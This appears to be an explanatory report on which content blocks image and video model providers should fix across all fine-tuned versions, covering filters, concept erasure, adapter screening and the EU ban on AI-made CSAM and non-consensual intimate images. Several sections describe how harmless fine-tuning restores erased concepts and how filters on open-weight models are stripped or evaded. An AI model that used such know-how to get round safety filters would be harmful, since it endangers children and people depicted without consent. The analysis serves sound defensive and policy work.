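# Which AI images and videos should be blocked on every fine-tuned model, and why

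## What is a central guardrail, and why would fine-tuned models share one?

Companies that build AI models for generating images and videos often let customers adapt them, so that a toy maker can have a version that draws its own characters and a film studio can have one that keeps to its house style. The company must then decide what to block on every version. A central guardrail is a safety measure that the company applies to all versions of its model, whoever adapted them. The clearest example is a filter that refuses every request for a sexual image of a child. People disagree about whether to block pornography, satire, slurs and pictures of armed groups on every version, and they disagree as much about what software can recognise as about harm or law.

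### From prompt to picture

Many familiar image tools, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models. Engineers train these models by mixing random noise into pictures and having a neural network estimate the noise. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and the two coefficients set the proportions at step $t$. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the true $\epsilon$. A network that estimates the noise well at every noise level can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

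The prompt, the user's written request, guides the removal of noise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) traces the prompt "a corgi in an astronaut suit" through Stable Diffusion. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The network then removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation than working at full size. At each step, it compares the partly formed image with the encoded text and adjusts the image to match. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

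The model can generate such a corgi even if nobody has ever photographed one, because its training data contained dogs and spacesuits and it can combine the two. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) points out that the same ability can combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual material, so it calls for guardrails in addition to careful selection of the training data.

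A video model produces many frames, and it often takes more than text as input. Freely available models such as Wan can animate a single photograph into a short clip. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced in July, makes 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. A filter therefore needs to check more than the prompt. An unobjectionable prompt such as "she turns round and smiles" can produce an unacceptable clip, depending on whose photograph came with it and what happens twenty seconds in.

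### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples so that it learns a style, subject or skill. The original is the base model and the result is a fine-tuned model. Three methods are common, and they differ in how much they change. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain, DreamBooth updates the entire model, which may hold billions of numbers. Textual inversion teaches the model to link one new word to a concept. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights that sit on top of the base model. People usually call the resulting file an adapter or "a LoRA".

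Each layer of the base model holds a large table of numbers, $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin tables, so the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, $B$ is 3,000 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 3,000, so together they hold 96,000 numbers, about one per cent as many. An adapter may therefore take up only a few megabytes, while a full image model, according to *LoRAShield* (2025), often exceeds five gigabytes. Users can also load several adapters at once, such as one for a cyberpunk style and one for the lighting, and produce combinations that nobody has tested.

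Many image adapters are built on a small number of base models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.7% of the 63,288 image adapters collected from one large hosting platform belonged to a single family of base models, FLUX. (CSAM, or child sexual abuse material, means images or videos that depict the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child.) The paper notes that adapters are cheap, which helps many legitimate creative uses but also makes misuse easy. It also reports that the descriptions accompanying adapters are incomplete and controlled by the uploader, so a provider cannot rely on them to learn what an adapter does.

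### The four parties, and who holds the model

The provider is the company that makes the model available, the customer fine-tunes it or builds a product on it, and the end user types the prompts. A customer needs to do little to fine-tune a model in Firefly, Adobe's image service. According to Adobe's *Create and train custom models*, the customer uploads 10 to 30 images of a style or subject, clicks to confirm having the rights to them, and waits between 30 minutes and several hours. The customer can then invite other people, who may generate images with the new model but may not retrain it or share it.

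The fourth party is the person depicted, who has no account with anyone and may never learn that the picture exists. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people in posts collected over 41 days from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Of these, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference comes from the choice of site, because a site central to the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets. The 55.8% is also approximate, because the software that separated celebrities from others was right on 88 of 100 test images. Still, any account of guardrails that considers only providers, customers and users leaves out many private individuals.

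How much a provider can do for that fourth party depends on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's own servers. Adobe hosts its custom models and customers reach them only through its platform, so every prompt and picture passes through machines Adobe controls. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. NVIDIA's *Fine-tune FLUX.1-dev 12B model using Dreambooth LoRA for custom image generation* explains how to do this on a desktop machine, and a person who follows it need not send any requests to the company that made FLUX.

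*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that users can trivially disable a filter that comes alongside a downloaded model, and can undo safeguards inside the model with enough further training. A provider can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall downloaded copies. A guardrail on an open-weight model can therefore at best make misuse laborious, and how laborious depends on where in the system the guardrail is.

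### Fixed blocks and adjustable filters

Many guardrails use a classifier, a program that scores how likely a prompt, image or video is to belong to a category, such as nudity. The provider sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. If the filter is adjustable, the customer can change the threshold or redefine the category. *SafeVision* (2025) demonstrates a filter that treats nude art as adult content under one instruction and as normal under another. A fixed block is a central guardrail that no customer can switch off.

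Providers need some policy of this kind because they may host too many adapters to handle each one separately. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of systems that run many adapters on shared machines, cites one case of more than a thousand adapters for a single model in a single region. The five most popular received over 70% of the requests. Those were language models, and image services may not show the same pattern. If they do, the remaining thousand or so adapters share less than 30% of the requests, and no provider is likely to write and test a separate safety policy for each. Yet the adapters have different purposes, so a rule that is right for one can be wrong for another.

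### Three customers

Suppose a provider hosts one base model for three customers. A children's publisher runs a picture-book model that young readers use to illustrate their own stories. A medical school runs an anatomy model for its students. A newspaper runs a political cartoon model that it trained on its cartoonists' drawings.

A reader asks the picture-book service to show the wolf eating the grandmother, with lots of blood. The publisher wants the service to refuse that request, or at least tone it down. The same rule would not work for the medical school, because its students need to see open-heart surgery.

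A medical student asks for a labelled drawing of adult genitals. Lei and colleagues use nearly this case to argue against uniform filters. A medical educator needs accurate anatomy that a generic filter may flag as explicit, while a parental control system needs a much stricter setting. Again, the medical school wants the image allowed and the publisher wants it blocked, and each is right for its own product.

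A cartoonist asks the newspaper's model to draw the prime minister as a puppet on an oil company's strings. A rule against depicting real politicians would barely affect the publisher or the medical school, but it would make the newspaper's model useless.

A ban on non-consensual intimate imagery looks like a rule that should not vary between customers, even though everything so far favours letting each customer set its own rules. Such imagery is any nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. An end user of any of the three models could request it by uploading a photograph of a neighbour and asking for a version without clothes. None of the three customers has any use for such an image. The anatomy model, whose nudity filter was relaxed for good reasons, is probably the most likely to comply, but the neighbour suffers the same injury whichever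 model makes the picture.

The cartoonist, though, might want to draw the prime minister as the emperor with no clothes. That drawing would show a recognisable person naked without their consent, so a block worded in the most obvious way would stop it too.

### For and against sharing rules

A provider that puts its effort into one shared filter will usually build a better one than a thousand customers who each build their own. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that image filters trained on one written policy did far worse when the policy changed, so letting every customer edit the rules is risky. A shared rule also prevents people from seeking out the model with the weakest protections. In the 4chan collection, Cui and colleagues traced most of the fakes to open-source models that lack guardrails, with Wan alone producing about two-thirds of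 the videos. If a provider let customers switch protections off, people could search its hosted models in the same way for the one with the fewest left. A determined user can still move to an open-weight model, which limits what any hosted block achieves, though casual users seem less likely to do so. A shared guardrail also makes it clearer who is responsible. Without one, the provider and the customer can each blame the other, leaving the neighbour with nobody to complain to. The provider can check every request to a hosted model, while the customer may be one person with a subscription and twenty photographs.

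The main argument against a shared guardrail is that it imposes one company's judgement on everyone. Lei and colleagues accept a uniform standard only for universally illegal content, but their own list of what to suppress for all users shows how contestable such lists are. It covers illegal content, infringement of intellectual property, and political content, and a ban on political content would shut down the newspaper's model. When Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five different policies, the share of "unsafe" images ranged from 0% to 59%. The policies at the two ends were deliberately extreme, so real companies will differ by less, but definitions do vary between organisations, jurisdictions and cultures. A shared filter also repeats its mistakes in every product, including false positives, where it blocks permitted content. OpenAI's *Introducing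 Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a filter that wrongly blocked one request in ten thousand would block some 400,000 a week.

A provider can ease some of this conflict by running the same classifier on every model while letting customers choose the threshold for blood or nudity. Filters are also getting better at following a given policy. Piao and colleagues trained one for this purpose that scored 72.2 across nine categories of harmful image, compared with 56.5 for the best general-purpose model in their comparison. As filters improve at this, quality becomes a weaker argument for fixed rules.

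The arguments from the weakest version and from responsibility depend on who bears the harm, not on how good the filter is. The scheme of Lei and colleagues treats sexuality and harassment as matters of personal tolerance and sets limits from a profile of the user's age, gender, religion and health. It does not account for the person in the picture. Relaxing the publisher's rule on blood would mainly affect its own readers, whose parents can choose another service, whereas relaxing the medical school's rule on undressing people in photographs would affect the neighbour.

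## Where must a guardrail sit to survive fine-tuning?

To protect the neighbour, a provider needs a block that still works after the medical school has trained its anatomy model. The provider can act on the base model's training data, the model's weights, incoming prompts and photographs, finished pictures, the customer's own training data and adapters, and the user's account. Fine-tuning changes the weights or adds to them, so measures outside the weights should survive it, but measures inside them may not. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this. Open-weight models pose a further problem because whoever downloads one also controls the system it runs on.

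### Leaving material out of the training data

The earliest measure is to filter the base model's training data. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects AI companies' own accounts of such measures for Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. Thorn did not audit these accounts. Google described matching images against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images and running classifiers to find new ones. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, separates sexual content from pictures of children so that no model learns from both. It reported that its sexual-content detector was about 95% accurate and that estimating age was more difficult.

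Harmless fine-tuning should do little damage here, because the model has no hidden ability to revive. But fine-tuning needs so few pictures that someone who wants to add what the makers of an open-weight model left out can easily do so. When a host runs the fine-tuning, it can at least inspect the pictures first.

A provider also has to get the filtering right before release, since a mistake passes to every model built on the base. Researchers have confirmed that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open-weight model, can generate CSAM. According to Portnoff and Simpson, it was still the most popular base model among offenders on the dark web in November 2024. Filtering can also remove content that some users need. A base model trained without nudity would suit the children's publisher, but the medical school would have to teach it anatomy from scratch.

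### Suppressing a concept in the weights

A provider can instead train the base model normally and then suppress one concept, such as nudity. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. In the version that Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, describe, the original model estimates the noise in a partly formed picture twice, once with the concept in the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates shows which way the concept pulls the picture. The edited model then learns to produce

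$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\varnothing} - \lambda(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing}),$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the estimate with the concept, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the estimate without it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because of the minus sign, a prompt that asks for the concept now pushes the picture away from it. Other methods retrain the text encoder so that an unsafe prompt produces nearly the same numbers as a safe one. That is about as close as such a model comes to learning to refuse.

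Suppression of this kind appeals to makers of open-weight models because there is no separate filter for a user to switch off. But it can be incomplete even before anyone fine-tunes the model. Every picture starts from random noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model can pass a test run from one fixed starting point and remain unsafe from others. A model may also be able to combine harmless concepts into a harmful picture, as *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) points out, and developers would not want to remove all of those concepts.

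### What harmless fine-tuning brings back

Li and colleagues removed the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog. After removal with ESD, a well-known method, 2% of test prompts still produced a gun. Fine-tuning with DreamBooth raised that to 24%, while fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter raised it to 6%. On one set of prompts designed to bring the concept back, however, the success rate rose from 20% to 60% with LoRA and to 51% with DreamBooth. A second set of such prompts became less successful against ESD after fine-tuning, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but most removal methods got worse on most measures.

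Fine-tuning a model on pictures of a dog can restore its ability to draw guns after that ability has been removed. Suppose the removal changes one layer's table of numbers from $W$ to $W + E$. An adapter trained on the dog leaves that table unchanged and adds its own $BA$, so the layer now uses $W + E + BA$. The training rewards only good pictures of the dog, so nothing prevents $BA$ from cancelling part of $E$.

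Li and colleagues traced some of the problem to particular attention heads, the components that relate parts of the picture to words in the prompt. Some heads change little during ordinary fine-tuning, and these are also the ones that return most readily to their original behaviour after a concept is removed. Their method leaves 30 of these heads untouched and edits the model elsewhere. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the share of prompts that produced guns rose from 0% to 6% with this protection and from 0% to 34% without it. The researchers offer no general guarantee against a person who deliberately fine-tunes on guns.

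Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *SPQR*. They applied eleven removal methods, fine-tuned each edited model on harmless data, and checked how often it then produced sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe pictures. Their robustness score is $R = 1/(1 + e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the change in harmfulness, so a model that stays exactly as safe scores 0.5. The table counts the methods that scored below 0.5.

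| Harmless fine-tuning | Methods that became less safe, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Adapter (LoRA), everyday photographs | 2 |
| Full retraining, everyday photographs | 4 |
| The same, tested with prompts written to defeat safeguards | 6 |
| Full retraining, captions in four other languages (average) | 6 |
| Full retraining, artistic images | 3 |
| Full retraining, medical images | 2 |

For most removal methods, adapters undid less of the removal than full retraining did, which helps hosts because most of their customers want adapters. The choice of method also mattered a great deal. RECE scored above 0.6 in every test, while AdvUnlearn stayed below 0.33. The ranking is more informative than the scores, because the formula takes harmfulness in percentage points and so magnifies small changes. A rise of two points lowers a score to 0.12. The mild result for medical images may not carry over to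 the anatomy model, because the paper's medical data came from chest X-rays and brain scans, which are very different from the naked bodies that nudity suppression has to handle.

A customer would probably not notice that the safeguards had weakened, because image quality improved after fine-tuning for all eleven methods.

There is less evidence on newer models. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a test on FLUX in which 12 of 43 images that raters had labelled safe moved to other categories after fine-tuning. Those 12 images were not necessarily harmful, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to old versions of Stable Diffusion.

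A host has the advantage of running the fine-tuning itself. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes to block, during fine-tuning, the weight changes most likely to restore the removed concept, whatever the training pictures show. A host could apply such a constraint to every customer's fine-tuning and test each model before anyone uses it, but a person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy can leave the constraint out.

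### What removal costs

Until recently, removing a concept from a model seemed to do little harm to its other output. Researchers usually checked for harm with one score for realism and another for roughly how well the picture matched the prompt. A removal method called DES, for example, lowered the match score only from 26.5 to 25.5 and slightly improved realism.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, with specific questions about each picture, such as how many vases it contains or whether the bird's beak is yellow. The original model scored 76.3. DES scored 71.6, and its accuracy on prompts about food fell by 13%. AdvUnlearn, which also did badly in the SPQR tests, scored 63.1. The paper links the loss to changes in the text encoder. Retraining it for safety pushes the numerical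 versions of different prompts closer together, so "three golden retrievers" becomes harder to distinguish from "two golden retrievers", or even from a prompt for a cat.

The paper's own method penalises this crowding and recovers most of the loss, scoring 75.4. It also cuts the average success rate of attempts to obtain unsafe pictures from 67.6% to 1.2%. The loss may therefore become small, but it affects every picture for every customer, including the toy maker whose users never ask for anything unsafe. A filter outside the model leaves the pictures it passes unchanged.

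### Checking requests and results

On a hosted model, a filter outside the weights still runs however the customer has changed them. The provider can check each request before generating anything. Civitai, which hosts user-made models, combines a keyword list with a classifier that also considers the user's earlier prompts. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) reports that Civitai had flagged 252,511 prompts for child sexual exploitation by January 2025. These made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies more than 900 million requests in about nine months. Civitai said human reviewers looked at every flagged prompt.

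Fine-tuning weakens prompt filters in one respect, because it can give words new meanings. If the toy maker trains a model to draw a character called Bobo, a general filter can't predict what "Bobo" will produce, and the name might equally refer to a real person. The filter can still check the other words in the prompt, but that doesn't guarantee the picture will be acceptable.

Uploaded photographs need a separate check. OpenAI told Portnoff and Simpson that it compares uploads with known abuse material and restricts editing when a classifier predicts that a picture shows a minor.

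An output filter examines the finished picture and needs no information about the adapter or the prompt, so fine-tuning affects it less than any other check. Fine-tuning can still weaken it, because a new style can produce pictures unlike those the classifier learned to recognise. Civitai put the accuracy of its output detectors at 75 to 80% and said that telling innocent from exploitative pictures of anime-style children was a challenge. Some hosts had no output filter. In April 2025, Invoke, a smaller image service, was monitoring prompts but was not yet scanning uploads or outputs for abuse material.

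None of these filters binds someone who runs a downloaded model.

### Filters that read a written policy

One output filter can serve the publisher, the medical school and the newspaper only if it applies different rules to each. Most older classifiers can't do this because their categories are fixed during training. In the *SafeVision* tests, a widely used nudity detector scored zero on pictures of weapons because it wasn't trained to find them.

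A policy-reading classifier takes a written policy along with the picture. It combines a vision model with a language model, so a provider can add a category by describing it, without collecting thousands of new examples. The larger version of SafeVision, one such classifier, took about a third of a second to classify a picture and explain the result, compared with five seconds for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. It classified 92.0% and 91.3% of pictures correctly on two collections that its own developers assembled. On UnsafeBench, an outside collection, it classified 71.4% correctly, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4o.

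The developers also tested SafeVision on eight categories absent from its training data, including gambling, cocaine and cults, giving it a definition and four written examples of each. It performed about as well as general models and much better than two earlier specialised filters. But it did worse when given too many examples, and a smaller version kept using the categories it had learned in training even when given new definitions.

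Piao and colleagues suggest that this sort of failure happens because a filter that learns by copying model answers under one policy can lose some of its general knowledge and memorise that policy's categories. They argue for reinforcement learning, in which the filter produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. Their own filter performed much better than competing filters but still made many mistakes.

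Even a filter that followed every policy perfectly would need a fixed core. The most permissive of the five policies that Piao and colleagues used forbids impersonation for fraud and doctored pictures of a person that come with a call to harass that person. It does not otherwise restrict adult or offensive material. A nude fake of the neighbour made for private use does not clearly break any of these rules, so a filter that followed the policy would probably allow it.

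A provider can deal with this by checking each picture twice. The first check uses a policy, or a separate classifier, that no customer can edit. The second uses the customer's own rules on blood, nudity or politics. The medical school can then permit surgery and anatomy in the second check without changing the rule that protects the neighbour. A carelessly worded exemption can't weaken the first check either.

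### Video

Video makes it harder to judge a request from its parts. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of two hands beside a knife. The photograph can become a harmless cooking clip if the prompt has the person chop vegetables, or a clip of self-harm if the prompt has them use the knife on themselves. An image filter that checks only the first frame will give the same result for both requests.

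The researchers assembled 392 pairs of starting frames and prompts across ten categories of harm and tested them on five video models. They also measured how well a text filter and an image filter, each working alone, would have blocked the pairs. The filters failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. The text filter did better where the prompt described the harm, but even for self-harm it stopped only 35% of the pairs. The filters and video models are a few years old, and newer ones may do better. But a better image filter working alone would still not help with the knife photograph, because the information it needs is in the prompt.

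A harmful video can look innocent, and so can the photographs and prompt used to make it. Ma and colleagues describe a user who uploads pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of them hugging. Whether the video deceives anyone depends on who the people are and how the user presents it, and checking the frames can't determine that.

A provider can inspect the finished clip as well as the request. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how Sora, the company's video app, checked prompts, several frames of each video, and transcripts of the generated speech. People who uploaded a photograph of someone had to state that they had that person's consent. OpenAI applied stricter rules to these videos, and stricter ones still if the person looked young. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026, a month after publishing this account, but other hosts can use the same design.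 A system that samples frames can miss something brief. Checking more frames reduces that risk but takes more computation.

### Screening what customers bring

A host can also examine the pictures a customer wants to train on, or an adapter the customer has made elsewhere. Screening the pictures should catch someone who uploads abuse material or forty nudes of a former partner. The dog photographs that restored a model's ability to generate guns would pass, because they contain nothing wrong, so the host also has to test the model after training.

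When someone uploads an adapter trained elsewhere, the hosting site does not receive the training images. Civitai reviews the tags, file names and sample images that come with an uploaded model, but in April 2025 it did not test new models for the ability to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before hosting them. It was considering a system that would run each model on a standard set of prompts and scan the results, and said a lack of hardware had caused the delay. The law may also restrict such tests. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that US federal law forbids creating CSAM even to test a safety system.

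In the meantime, Civitai relied heavily on reports from users. It had taken down 282 models that could produce child abuse or exploitation material, and had put 15 back after adding safeguards. It keeps a list of hashes of removed models, blocks uploads that match, and checks its existing collection for matches every day. Invoke uses a similar list that Thorn maintains. These lists cost little to run, but they only work on models that somebody has already found.

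Enforcement was weaker for tools that undress people in photographs. Civitai had banned them outright, but by January 2025 it had removed four, according to Portnoff's figures, compared with 183 models optimised for child abuse material. Moderators looked for the tools by manually searching titles and descriptions, so they could easily have missed one with a bland description.

Civitai also removes unwanted concepts from models that run on its own servers by attaching a small component that suppresses them. If the host adds this component after the customer has finished fine-tuning, the fine-tuning can't weaken it. The component may not be very strong. When Li and colleagues tested the published technique on guns, 22% of prompts still produced a gun before any fine-tuning. Civitai wanted to extend the measure to the models people download, but users could presumably remove the component from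 those.

### Accounts

A user who fails to get a forbidden picture from one model may try another. If the provider keeps records by account, it can detect repeated attempts across all its models, however customers have tuned them. Civitai warns users who appear to be asking for abuse material, and had shown this warning almost 1.7 million times by April 2025. It suspends users who keep trying. OpenAI bans developers whose products repeatedly break its rules, which gives developers a reason to monitor their own users.

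Banned users can open new accounts, so Invoke has introduced ways to recognise them. It caught 3,302 prompts seeking abuse material on its hosted service and reported every one to the US clearing house for such cases. Invoke has no figures for its open-source version, which people run on their own machines, because it receives no data from those machines.

### What a licence can add

The maker of an open-weight model can still attach conditions to the download. Meta's policy for its open models forbids using them to exploit children. A maker could go further and require a working filter on every product built from its model. An anonymous user at home can ignore such a term, but it has some force against an identifiable company with paying customers, and it gives a hosting platform a clear reason to remove an adapter that violates it.

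Even companies that build on a model may not know what protections it has. Mistral, a French AI company, relied on Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, for image generation. In April 2025, Mistral had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs was doing to limit its models' ability to produce child abuse material. A licence that required filters would at least have made Mistral ask Black Forest Labs about its protections.

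### Where to put a fixed block

Only a hosted model can have a fixed block. The provider should rely mainly on checking the finished output on its own servers, after all adapters have run, under a policy that customers can't edit. Account records make the check harder to get past through repeated attempts. Suppressing the blocked content in the model's weights is a useful second barrier, provided that the provider retests it after each round of fine-tuning. For open-weight models, the maker's best opportunity to block content is before release, when choosing the training data.

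For some categories, checking the output alone isn't enough. A nude from the anatomy model looks much the same whether it shows an invented person or a real private individual. The uploaded photograph or the images used to train the adapter show the difference. A block that protects real people therefore has to compare the output with those images, so the provider needs to keep them until the check is done.

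## Which blocks are fixed today, and what justifies fixing one?

A provider that can enforce a fixed block must still decide what it should cover. Google's documentation, for example, separates what no customer can change from what a customer can adjust and what needs Google's approval. Since 2 December 2026, European law has made providers answerable for two kinds of output, whatever their own policies allow. For everything else, a provider needs its own reasons, which six tests can help to judge.

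### What Google fixes and what it lets customers change

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the controls on text from Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Customers cannot switch off the filters for CSAM and sensitive personal information. They can adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

An adjustable filter scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be harmful and on how severe the harm would be. Google sorts the scores into four levels, from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. In Google's sample code, a developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest setting, the harassment filter blocks the reply. A comedy app would want a looser setting,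 which would harm no one. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, all four filters are off by default.

Google has separate rules for pictures and video. The table draws on Google Cloud's guides to Gemini's image generation and to the video model Veo, and on its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers an older image model.

| Google service | What Google blocks or forbids for everyone | What a customer can set | What needs Google's approval |
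|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, text | CSAM; sensitive personal information | Filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content | On some versions, a mode that returns scores without blocking |
| Gemini, images | By policy: child sexual abuse, non-consensual intimate imagery, sexually explicit content, violent extremism, self-harm, hate speech, harassment | Some filters, including whether people may appear | Children, in some cases |
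| Imagen, images | The same policy | How strictly to filter sensitive content; whether people and children may appear | The ability to change a safety threshold; children, in some cases |
| Veo, video | The same policy | Whether children may appear | Children; photorealistic prominent people |

A ban in a policy is weaker than a fixed block. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans users from making certain content, but somebody who gets past the filters can still make it. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions to any part of the policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. This includes the ban on child sexual abuse material, although it is hard to imagine Google making an exception there.

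The medical school might need such an exception. The policy's example of forbidden sexual content is material made for pornography or sexual gratification, so an anatomy drawing is probably acceptable. The sexual-content filter may still block it, and with Imagen the school would have to ask its Google account team for permission to change the filter's threshold.

Veo's approval rules are a compromise between fixed blocks and free choice. Veo rejects a video showing a child unless the developer has changed a setting and Google has added the project to a list of approved customers. Google also restricts photorealistic videos of prominent people. The newspaper's drawing of the prime minister as a puppet isn't photorealistic, so this restriction shouldn't block it. The restriction doesn't protect the neighbour, who isn't prominent and has to rely on the sexual-content filter.

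Whether Google's filters check prompts or finished pictures also matters for fine-tuned models. For Gemini's images, the published error codes for dangerous, toxic and vulgar content apply only to prompts, while those for sexual, violent and hateful content cover both prompts and finished pictures. A filter that checks only the prompt will probably miss a vulgar picture if fine-tuning has given an innocent word a new meaning.

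Google's guides describe the filters for each model but do not specify whether they also cover versions that customers have fine-tuned. According to the Gemini guide, the filters do not act on the model itself, so they could technically cover those versions. But Google does not update the adjustable filters on model versions it has already released. A fixed block needs updates on old versions too, because otherwise people who want forbidden pictures can look for the version with the oldest filter.

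Other companies differ widely in what they block. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German guide to the new European rules, reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts for naked or sexual pictures of a person, though users can get round these blocks. At the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexual fakes of real people, including children. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, mostly hosts other people's work. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that in a European watchdog's test, seven of the site's nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

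### What European law now requires

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans AI systems that make CSAM and those that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company can break the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, such as an app that undresses people in photographs.

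A company can also break the rule with a system built for an innocent purpose. It does so if the system's design, training or features make the forbidden output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", a user can get that output without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The rule therefore covers general image generators, including those marketed for picture books and product photographs.

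The regulation sets no minimum rate at which an output must appear to count as reproducible. A low rate may be enough, because users can try again. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model with an adapter, guns appeared for 6% of prompts. If a forbidden picture appeared at that rate and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting it at least once in twenty attempts would be $1 - 0.94^{20}$, or about 71%.

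The regulation's preamble lists safeguards that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design, and guardrails that check prompts as they arrive
- controls on outputs, and software that classifies and filters content
- restrictions on use, and ways to detect abuse
- a procedure for people to report material and have the provider act on it

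A provider doesn't have to use all of them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A filter isn't automatically unlawful if someone fools it, but the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A company that keeps control of its system through a website or platform can do more, and the preamble suggests that it could follow up and report cases of misuse.

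Customers have a lighter duty. The law calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and it only forbids deployers from using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. If the medical school is only a deployer, it can lawfully teach anatomy with a model that lacks proper safeguards. A host therefore can't meet its own duty by giving the school a switch and telling it to be careful. For these two kinds of content, the law comes close to requiring a fixed block on hosted image models, though it never uses the term.

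Fines for violating the bans can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

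NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU at the start of December, a day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge the law, but it will probably be harder to enforce against small sites with little to lose than against Google or Adobe. The Commission has started with the companies that lead users to the tools, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

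Britain, like the EU, regulates the tools as well as the pictures. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) guides police on new offences covering tools that create fake intimate images.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

If someone uses the anatomy model to make a nude picture of their neighbour, either the host or the medical school might be responsible. That depends on whether fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification" and on who counts as the provider afterwards. The regulation adds no definition of that phrase, so the answer has to come from the rule's purpose and its other wording.

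A host would probably have trouble arguing that fine-tuning through its own tool is a significant modification of its system. A customer who uploads twenty photographs and clicks a button is using a feature as the host intended, and the regulation expressly counts "user-facing functionalities" among the things that can make an output foreseeable.

Someone who downloads a model and trains it for weeks on pornography has a much better claim to have made something new. Loading a ready-made adapter into a downloaded model is harder to classify, because the adapter's creator may have done substantial training but the user only adds a small file. If the legal test is the user's effort, the model's original maker remains exposed to liability for many adapters it has never seen. If the test is how much the model changed, an adapter that adds a new sexual capability could count as a significant change.

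Filters present a similar difficulty because removing one from a downloaded model can be trivial. The maker of an open-weight model might therefore seem to have offered a system that produces the banned material without significant modification. Under the new rules as Köver describes them, however, a person who deliberately alters an open model, for example by removing its protections, has made a separate system and is liable for it.

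The regulation itself is less explicit. It says when an original provider stops being the provider of a changed system, but that provision is part of the rules on high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or credit. An ordinary image generator isn't normally high-risk. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says provider duties shift when someone modifies a high-risk system or significantly changes a general-purpose model.

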